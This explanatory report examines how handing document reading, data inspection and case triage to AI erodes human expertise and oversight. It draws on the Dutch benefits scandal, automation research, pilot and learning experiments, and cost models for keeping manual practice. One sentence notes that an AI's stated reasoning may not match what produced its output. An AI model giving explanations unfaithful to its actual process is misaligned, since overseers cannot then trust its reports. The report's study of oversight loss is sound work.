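# Loss of human perception and expertise when organisations hand reading, data inspection and triage to AI

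## What organisations hand to AI and what people stop seeing

When an organisation lets artificial intelligence (AI) read its documents, examine its data or decide which cases a person sees first, the people who used to do that work get less practice at it. Delegation, which means handing a person's task to an AI system with or without a human check on the result, can save a lot of time. But staff can also lose the skill, or newcomers never gain it, leaving nobody able to tell when the AI is wrong. Engineers and psychologists encountered a similar problem decades ago in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Research on AI in offices and clinics is much newer, and parts of it are still disputed.

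### From raw record to decision

A Dutch benefits scandal is an unusually well documented example. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) recounts how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit applications that might be fraudulent. An application might pass through an agency of this kind as follows. The raw record, meaning the original evidence before anyone has selected or summarised it, is who looked after the children, for how many hours and at what price. The application form makes the first selection by asking about only some of this. An algorithm then sorts the applications, and the Dutch one counted dual nationality as a risk factor. An official reads the file of a flagged application and summarises it as a finding and an amount to repay. Someone then adds up the findings, and a minister receives the total.

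To find out whether a particular family had cheated, a minister would have to go back through two summaries, a sort and a selection. In the Dutch case, a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The inquiry condemned the authority's conduct as a whole, and the algorithm was one part of that conduct.

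In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) used the term "uncertainty absorption" for the general pattern in which one part of an organisation draws a conclusion and passes it on without the evidence and doubts behind it. Organisations need to do this, because no minister can read every file and an agency in which everybody forwarded everything would decide nothing. But the recipient can no longer weigh the evidence and has to judge the sender instead. If an official who thinks fraud is only slightly more likely than not writes "suspected fraud", nobody further up can tell how unsure the official was.

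Someone who receives a report from a person can consider the sender's track record and telephone them. An AI summary gives the recipient weaker clues to its reliability. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Asking the system to explain its output is of limited help, because its stated reasoning may not match what produced the output.

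What people stop seeing depends on whether they hand AI the reading, the data inspection or the triage. In reading, the system takes in documents such as interview transcripts or case files and returns a summary or an answer. The person reads the system's words instead of the witness's, so hesitation and tone tend to be lost, along with whatever the system treated as irrelevant. In data inspection, the system works through tables, measurements or images and returns a pattern, perhaps a trend or a chart. The person no longer sees details such as impossible ages in one column or a clinic whose entries stop in March. In triage, the system sorts cases by urgency or risk. This leaves each record intact but determines which cases people examine first, closely or at all. An official who reads every flagged application in full may still know nothing about the others.

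Mistakes in summaries and charts are easier to catch than mistakes in triage. A reader can check a doubtful summary against the original, and an analyst who sees an odd chart may go back to the rows of data. But nothing prompts anyone to recheck a case at the bottom of a triage list, because nobody is looking at it.

### How much of this work AI already does

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, found in August 2026 that 16% used AI daily at work, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%).

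Reading and data analysis are among the tasks people most often use generative AI for. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, found that 61.3% of workers whose job includes reading documents for technical information used generative AI to do it, as did 57.5% of those whose job includes analysing data to identify trends. These tasks are exceptions, because fewer than half of workers used AI in most of the occupations and tasks studied. The paper describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The share of working hours is smaller still. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that 5.3% of US working hours involved generative AI in August 2026, down from 6.3% in the second quarter.

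Other surveys give quite different totals, mostly because their respondents and questions differ. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of US workers used AI for their work at least once a month. *AI at work* (LSE and Protiviti, 2026) found that 74% of professional employees around the world used it, up from 29% in 2024.

Gallup's November report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), found that frequent AI users spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in mental effort. In the figures Exame gives, 52% of frequent users spent less time gathering information and 21% spent more time reviewing and correcting work. These answers are self-reported and the two shares need not match, but they suggest that more people have reduced the time they spend looking than have increased the time they spend checking.

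Surveys of this kind probably undercount the use of AI for triage. A clerk who works down a ranked queue may not know that a model ranked it, and would then not report using AI. Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that one in five US employees in the second quarter of 2026 did not know whether their employer had integrated AI tools.

### What people learn by looking

Perceptual expertise is the trained ability to notice what matters in raw records, often without being able to state a rule for it. An experienced benefits officer may sense that an invoice is wrong before working out why. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of industrial plants developed a similar sense. Experienced operators could move a process to a new level with very few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. Some operators came into the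 control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

Bainbridge argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. How quickly they can recall it depends on how often they use it. Classroom teaching without practice does little, because trainees have no framework for making sense of it.

Reading many ordinary files teaches a person how much they vary, which helps them recognise one that falls outside the usual range. Someone who sees only suspicious files doesn't learn this. Feedback on outcomes matters as much, because an officer who clears files for years without hearing what became of them doesn't find out which decisions were wrong. AI triage can remove both the experience and the feedback, because the ordinary files never reach a person and nobody learns how they turned out unless the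 organisation goes back to examine them.

Even a very good summary may teach its reader less than a clumsy record would. Bainbridge drew on memory research suggesting that people remember material better the more they have to work out its meaning. If a display presents information so well that operators take it in without thinking, they may learn little about the process behind it. Bainbridge offered this as speculation, but the concern fits AI summaries well.

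### Bainbridge's argument

The paper's main argument begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and takes on the new duties of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators need skill to take over from automation, but the automation has removed their chances to practise. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may no longer have that skill. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running did.

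Research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If the organisation installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear on what basis a human should overrule it. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

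These problems get worse over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant were its former manual operators, who relied on skills they had learned before automation. Their successors would not have those skills. So the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on human training.

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, systems that perform many steps on their own, and conclude that prolonged oversight wears down the abilities people need to do it. Their position paper relies partly on early studies and users' own reports.

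Bainbridge was writing about plants where operators might have only minutes or seconds to respond to a fault, and noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. Office work is easier in this respect, because an analyst who distrusts a summary can usually take an afternoon to read the file. But failures are harder to notice. Plants have alarms, and Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", whereas a summary that leaves out the decisive paragraph looks the same as one that includes it.

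### Four failures that people run together

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The best-known medical evidence, a contested Polish study of colonoscopy, also suggests deskilling.

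Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during the years of training. Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, call it "upskilling inhibition" and treat it separately from the erosion of existing expertise. Lenharo reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, a skill they would need to supervise AI. The trial covered only one task and one quiz, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

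Mis-skilling, which means learning the AI's errors as if they were correct practice, has the least evidence of the four. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed a recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which it had learned to do from a decade of mostly male hiring. Recruiters consulted its recommendations, but Frimpong points out that no independently verified account of the aftermath exists, so it is unknown whether the tool changed how they judged candidates themselves.

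Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence that a person could have seen, as when an official follows a fraud flag even though receipts on the desk show it is wrong. The official may be highly skilled. Switching off the AI removes this error but exposes the other failures, which show up in unaided performance (how well a person does the task alone).

Refresher practice may help a deskilled expert, but not somebody who never learned the skill. A mis-skilled employee will score very well on any test that uses the AI's answers as the key, so the test has to use independently established outcomes.

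### Measuring what a tool misses

Two numbers describe how well a tool, or a person, separates problem cases from sound ones. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that it catches. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it correctly clears. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 benefit applications, of which 50 are fraudulent, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% (the figures are invented):

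| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 895 of 1,000 applications correctly, fewer than the 950 it would get right by flagging nobody. Of the 135 families it flags, 95 have done nothing wrong. Lowering the threshold for a flag would catch more fraud but also flag more innocent families.

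Officials who carefully review the flagged files will find the 95 false alarms but not the 10 missed frauds, which are among the 865 files that nobody opens. If they checked a random sample of 100 cleared files, there would still be about a 29% chance of finding none of the ten. Reading only flagged files also distorts the officials' sense of what is normal, because fraud makes up about 30% of those files but only 5% of all applications.

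Both numbers describe one tool, at one threshold, on one population of cases, rather than AI in general. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that on well-defined tasks where AI has overtaken human experts, it has often gone from well below their level to matching or beating it within one or two years. Organisations replace their tools more slowly, because they have to test and buy new ones and build routines around them. The Dutch authority kept its algorithm for six years. A tool in daily use may therefore run on a model well behind the current best.

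The research has a similar lag. Margondai and colleagues caution that the largest synthesis of experiments on people working with AI, which covers 106 experiments, draws mostly on simpler systems that predate today's leading language models. Poor results from those systems are weak evidence about a new tool. A high score for a new model is also no evidence about the older model inside a hospital's software. Anyone judging whether AI should do a task therefore needs the installed version's error rates, measured on the organisation's own cases and remeasured after each update.

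## How skill fades without practice

An organisation can retest its AI tool after every update, but the skills of the people who check the tool change too. People who are out of practice have more reason to delegate, so they get even less practice.

### How the loss builds on itself

Skill usually starts to fade when people make fewer attempts of their own. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year as they began using AI to plan radiotherapy. One dosimetrist, who works out how to deliver the radiation to the tumour, normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but after seeing the AI's plan she often stopped at one or two. No errors occurred, but she got roughly half as much practice.

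Fewer attempts also mean less feedback. In programming, this feedback is easy to count because faulty code often produces an error message. In Anthropic's coding trial, described more fully in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers had to use an unfamiliar tool. The median programmer with an AI assistant ran into one error, compared with three in the group without one. Some of the extra errors came from misunderstanding the tool, so the programmers had to learn how it worked to fix them.

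Some kinds of practice decline more than others. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), software developers said that when they worked with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often, talked through fewer problems with colleagues and got slightly less feedback on their code. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems on their own, about as often as before.

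People get worse at recalling and noticing things when they have less practice and feedback. A physicist in the radiotherapy study said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right, "even when they're not perfect". People may also lose confidence. Another participant said they sometimes doubted themselves after disagreeing with the AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons why using AI leads people to delegate more. Once AI has done a task in seconds, doing it by hand feels like more effort than it used to. And people who rarely work without AI don't find out what they are capable of. Both effects get stronger each time they delegate.

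Falling confidence is the least certain part of this account. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who used AI in a school experiment overestimated how much they had learned. Overconfident people may delegate just as much as people who have lost confidence, because they see no risk in it. They are also less likely to ask for practice.

### Which skills fade fastest

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimated that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. An employee who still works quickly may therefore have become less accurate. The estimates are for skills with a physical component, so they are only a rough guide to reading case files or checking data.

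Mental skills may fade faster than physical ones. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles and found that cognitive tasks were more vulnerable than physical tasks. After more than a year without practice, performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would put an average performer below about nine in ten of the group's scores from straight after training.

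However, much of this research used simple material such as word lists. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* that skill at complex tasks may fade less because people process them more deeply during training. In an earlier experiment with a complex command-and-control simulation, individuals' performance fell by only 0.11 standard deviations over eight weeks. Long tests may explain part of the difference, since they give people time to relearn the task.

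Most of these studies also looked at people who had stopped doing a task altogether. Someone who supervises AI still sees the work, which might be enough to maintain the skill. Airline pilots are a good test of this, because they have supervised automation for decades.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 working airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with and without various automatic systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off (the flight director shows a pilot which control movements to make). Even so, their ability to scan the instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact.

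Their navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one of the 16 flew the whole procedure without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Nearly all of them could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they had difficulty keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next.

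The researchers also switched off the warning system and introduced instrument faults. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. Seven of the 11 who did compare also strayed. The pilots were better at noticing a fault than at working out what it was and responding. Similarly, an office worker might sense that an AI summary is odd and still act on it.

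About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. This suggests that watching automation preserves a skill only if the person actively follows what it is doing.

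The evidence for that is fairly weak, because the study was small and nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. Some may always have been distractible and poor at navigating. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that tested pilots before and after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

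### What happens when researchers take the AI away

Experiments on generative AI usually let one group practise with it and another without it, then test both groups unaided. The largest single trial took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports that some of the pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, while others used a version that acted as a tutor and gave hints instead of answers.

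The chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the later exam without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, and those who had used the tutor scored about the same as them, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. How well people work with AI is therefore a poor guide to what they are learning.

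Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 adults from an online research platform. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and one group had an assistant based on GPT-5 that had access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%.

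That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened everybody with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the others. A third experiment used reading comprehension questions and found a gap of 76% against 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more questions, although the difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

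These sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so participants are unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work. It seems more likely that the AI group had practised less and was less willing to keep trying without help. Participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. The experiments are therefore better evidence that AI reduces persistence than that it destroys an established skill. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

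Shen and Tamkin's trial studied programmers learning something new. They knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those who had an AI assistant for the tasks did worse on the quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic puts their average time saving at about two minutes.

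Screen recordings helped to explain this. The researchers sorted the programmers with AI into six groups by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
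| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People who handed the debugging to the AI scored lowest. Those who copied out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it, but their quiz scores were not notably different, so extra time alone doesn't seem to help. However, these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

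The assistant in that trial worked through a chat window, whereas coding agents edit the files themselves and leave people with even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a simple web game. They compared an agent that wrote the code with a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so its users had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent produced more accurate code but did much worse on questions about how their own code worked.

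All the students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better, even though they started from better code, and did worse once the researchers adjusted for this advantage. Beginners using the agent submitted code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. An employer who looks only at finished work could easily miss this. Since both groups had some AI help, the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with students working without AI.

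### Two workplaces

Experiments lasting an hour can't show what happens over months or years of ordinary work. Apart from the colonoscopy research, most of the workplace evidence comes from interviews and observation.

The radiotherapy study, one of the more detailed examples, covered the first 12 months of routine use of an AI planning system at a hospital group with five sites. Ehsan and colleagues worked with 42 professionals and carried out 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff described their thinking as they worked. Planning became 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

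After a few months, staff began to describe a decline in their skills that these figures didn't show. A senior oncologist who used to sense immediately when a complex plan was wrong said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. In a workshop, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without AI at the researchers' request, but took longer than they used to.

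This is suggestive but doesn't measure how much skill anyone lost. The exercise was informal, and the researchers report no timed test from before the AI arrived. People worried about a new system may also be quick to blame it when they work slowly. During the year the researchers added a feature showing which colleagues had made earlier decisions and why, so the hospital was not using the AI in its original form. Some staff also chose to keep in practice, and one oncologist made at least one plan a week without AI.

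Staff at an accounting firm had forgotten how to do routine tasks, but this became obvious only after the firm stopped using its fixed-asset software. The software managed assets such as buildings and equipment and did much of the accounting for them automatically. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how managers decided to drop it even though it seemed to work well. Its replacement left more of the work to the accountants, and *AI and skillsets* (UQ SchoolsNet, 2024) reports significant disruption for clients.

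*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to model how this happens. Reliance on the software made both the accountants and the firm complacent. People then paid less attention to what the software was doing, made less effort to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Workers and managers may not notice that skill is disappearing, because the software keeps producing results.

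The model comes from a single firm, and other accountants checked whether it seemed plausible. However, it fits the radiotherapy study well. Both organisations could see what people and software produced together, but learned little from this about what the people could do alone.

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that drivers with automatic gearboxes don't need to change gear by hand. The accountants, however, remained responsible for work they no longer understood. Rinta-Kahila (2024) recounts that their manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the team's complacency. That view may be reasonable if the years of saved work were worth more than the disruption, but the firm never knowingly made that choice.

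### People who never learn the skill

The accountants and oncologists already had skills when they began using AI, but someone who trains with AI from the beginning may never acquire them. Liu and colleagues cite *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) for the concern that AI takes away the practice through which trainee doctors develop lasting competence. For example, a trainee who always sees the AI's reading of a scan first gets little practice at forming a judgement without it.

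Never-skilling could be worse than deskilling because later skills depend on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but pupils must understand before they can learn algebra. A deskilled expert may also remember that a task used to be easier, but a newcomer has nothing to compare with.

Some observations from radiotherapy fit this. Experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the planning system, and one senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases. But inexperienced people misjudge more often with or without AI, so these observations don't show that the system held back their training.

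Direct evidence from clinical trainees is still lacking. The trials described here tested school pupils, computing students, programmers and online volunteers, mostly for no more than a few hours. To show never-skilling in medicine, researchers would need to follow trainees who learned with AI and trainees who learned without it until both groups were qualified doctors, then compare their unaided performance.

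*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such evidence is hard to get. Usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only what they do with AI, not what they are learning. Controlled studies can measure learning but are much smaller. The paper leaves open whether AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

Never-skilling can also affect experienced staff. More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had at least seven years' experience, and their average quiz score was also lower with AI. Experienced staff who use AI for every unfamiliar task may keep their old skills but learn few new ones.

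### When people keep what they learned with AI

People who learn with AI can retain as much as those who learn without it. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) reports an experiment in which beginners learned programming with or without Codex, an early AI code generator. Those with Codex made more progress during training. When neither group had Codex, they then did about as well as the others, and slightly better a week later, although that last difference was not statistically significant. A week is a longer delay than Liu and colleagues used in their experiments.

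Using AI may also leave people's skill unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without a technical background, who could do data science tasks with AI but lost the extra ability when the AI was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". An organisation might be happy with this, provided it doesn't rely on those consultants to check the AI's analysis.

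The difference between these cases seems to be how much of the thinking people do themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* draws this conclusion from the trials. The beginners with Codex had to modify code by hand after generating it, so they couldn't simply accept an answer. In the second of Liu and colleagues' experiments, people who asked the AI for hints later solved 76% of problems, about the same as the control group, while those who asked for answers solved 65%.

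However, this comparison is weakened because people chose for themselves whether to ask for hints. Participants who had access to the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Having access to an AI they didn't use is unlikely to explain the difference, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same could be true of people who asked for hints. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which pupils got the tutor. In that trial, the hints largely prevented the harm.

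Using AI in a way that avoids harming learning does not necessarily speed it up. The tutor's pupils only matched those who had practised alone. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who used AI in the more thoughtful ways also scored about the same as those without it, apart from two people who averaged 86%. Prior knowledge may matter too, since the Codex experiment suggested that learners who already knew more about programming benefited more.

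Employees under time pressure may not use AI in these more thoughtful ways. The fastest programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial were the four who had the assistant write everything, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. An employer who rewards speed will tend to encourage the same behaviour, even if the tool can explain its work.

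## Deciding which tasks to hand over

An employer who rewards speed may know that staff are losing skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Handing over a task can still be sensible, because it frees money and time. But the saving is immediate and easy to count, while the loss of skill comes later, is uncertain and falls partly on other people.

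### Why the choice leans towards AI

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who decides how much a worker uses AI. AI raises output immediately, but the worker practises less and gradually loses skill. In the model, someone who uses AI half the time eventually has half the skill they could have had.

Their formulas show how a manager can foresee a decline in output and still prefer the early gain from AI. In an illustrative case, a fully skilled worker produces 100 units without AI, and the tool helps novices and experts equally. A manager who discounts the future at 10% a year would use AI for an eighth of the work. Output would rise to about 111 at first, then settle at about 98 as the worker's skill fades. A less patient manager, who discounts at 30%, would use AI for a quarter of the work, and output would rise to about 119 before settling at about 94.

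The manager may also have changed jobs before the decline begins. In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) models a whole firm and finds no lost output until 2032, then losses of 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The dates depend heavily on the assumptions, but a loss that takes years to appear is unlikely to influence this year's budget.

Much of the loss falls outside the organisation's budget. Trainees miss the practice that would have made them experts. Later employers hire people whose years of experience have taught them less than the same years once did. Clients get worse decisions when the system fails. Workers also lose an investment, since Catrinescu estimates that they financed 93% of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces.

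### A rule for keeping some work by hand

An organisation can keep its staff in practice by having them do a share of cases without AI. This is worth paying for if:

cases done by hand × time saved per case × wage

is less than

(chance of failure × extra errors × cost of an error) + value of AI errors caught.

Suppose a benefits office handles 20,000 applications a year and its staff do 5% of them, or 1,000, by hand. If each takes half an hour longer without AI, and the full cost of an hour of staff time is €40, keeping this manual practice costs an extra 1,000 × 0.5 × €40, or €20,000 a year.

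The chance of failure is the chance in any year that the AI breaks down or the office has to withdraw it, perhaps because of a court ruling or a price rise. Suppose this is 10%, and that the office would then handle 5,000 applications over three months without AI. If practised staff get 4% of these wrong and unpractised staff 8%, the unpractised staff would make 200 more errors. The cost of an error is the average harm from one wrong decision, whoever suffers it. If that is €500, being ready for a failure is worth 10% × 200 × €500, or €10,000 a year.

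AI errors caught are the mistakes that practised staff notice in ordinary work and unpractised staff would miss. If there are 30 of these a year, catching them is worth €15,000. The total benefit is €25,000, so the practice is worth its cost. All these numbers are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
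| None | €20,000 | €25,000 | Yes |
| The chance of failure is 2% | €20,000 | €17,000 | No |
| Practised staff catch 10 extra AI errors | €20,000 | €15,000 | No |
| Staying in practice takes 10% of cases | €40,000 | €25,000 | No |
| An error costs €5,000 | €20,000 | €250,000 | Yes |
| The office counts only €100 of each error | €20,000 | €5,000 | No |

The cost of an error usually matters most, because it affects both parts of the benefit and varies so much. A payment that arrives a week late might cost a family very little, whereas a false accusation of fraud could ruin it. The last row shows what happens when the family bears €400 of a €500 error and the office ignores that share. Stopping the practice then saves the office money, but the families lose more than the office saves.

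The share of cases that people need to do by hand is probably the hardest number to estimate, since most research on skill loss is about people who had stopped a task completely. The benefit of doing cases by hand also takes time to appear, because staff who stopped practising last month are still good at the work. The office should therefore use the error rates it expects after a few years.

The rule leaves out the cost of the extra errors people may make compared with the AI. If the AI gets 2% of applications wrong and practised staff get 4% wrong, handling 1,000 cases by hand produces 20 more errors. These cost €10,000, enough to reverse the answer in the original example. The office could avoid some of this cost by running the AI after staff have decided and rechecking the cases where the two disagree.

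### Why better AI can reduce human effort

Practised staff catch AI errors only if they look for them, and a more accurate tool gives them less reason to look. The best-known evidence for this is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper for which Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications used data on real people who had taken an international skills test, so each had a correct answer.

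Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI or one of three tools, and told them how accurate their tool was. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the main analysis covered the other 32:

| Tool | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 |
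| Almost always right | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The gap was wider, but only borderline significant, on a 10-point score that took account of recruiters' confidence. The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time when they have a better tool, but only weak evidence that they decide worse as a result.

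Dell'Acqua's explanation is that checking takes effort, so people check only when they doubt the tool enough. As the tool improves, they doubt it less and more often follow it without checking, sometimes when it is wrong.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same figures that people should be taken out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better tool would have made 85% of decisions correctly on its own, but recruiters who used it got only about 74% right because they overruled it. Collins also doubts that the difference between the two tools would replicate, partly because Dell'Acqua gave recruiters differently worded descriptions of the tools as well as different accuracy figures.

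The more recent *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) suggests that the loss of effort is real but fairly small. In an online experiment, people judged whether statements were true. They made less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their own judgement. They also gave the AI's prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident. The best arrangement was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction for those cases added almost nothing.

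That experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later, people would still decide some of the cases, but people and AI together would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. However, the participants were untrained people checking facts, and an expert may know things about a case that the AI has no access to.

People may also check less because they reasonably expect to find nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test in which one AI model reviewed another's drafts and was told how often they contained errors. In 96% of reviews it looked up either every line or nothing, and it switched from nothing to every line at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. If people behave at all similarly, telling staff that a tool is 98% accurate could stop much of their checking.

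A more reliable tool can also make skill harder to maintain. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers learn by stepping in when the AI fails, so rarer failures mean less practice. To keep their skill, workers must be involved in a share of the work equal to g ÷ (l × f + g), where g is the rate of forgetting, l the rate of learning and f the chance that the AI fails. With the paper's illustrative rates (g = 0.3 and l = 0.5), that share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Involvement includes reviewing the AI's work, and planned practice could make up for rarer failures. Still, given these figures, it is risky to assume that doing 5% of cases by hand will be enough to maintain skill.

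### Why firms may train too few juniors

Even an organisation that expects to need experts may not train them, because a trained person can leave for a competitor. Singh and colleagues summarise the economist Gary Becker's 1962 argument that a firm that teaches a skill useful to every employer must then pay the worker as much as any rival would, so it can't recover the cost of the training. Trainees therefore pay for their own training by accepting lower wages while they learn.

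Income from junior work has helped firms pay to train junior staff. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The firm earns money immediately, and the associate learns from the work. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income and has to pay for the training some other way.

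AI can also make training more profitable. In Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI*, the outcome depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If AI makes experts far more productive, a firm may still want apprentices even though their early work is worth less. Rayo describes these opposing effects as "a race between the two" (quoted in Kellogg Insight, 2026).

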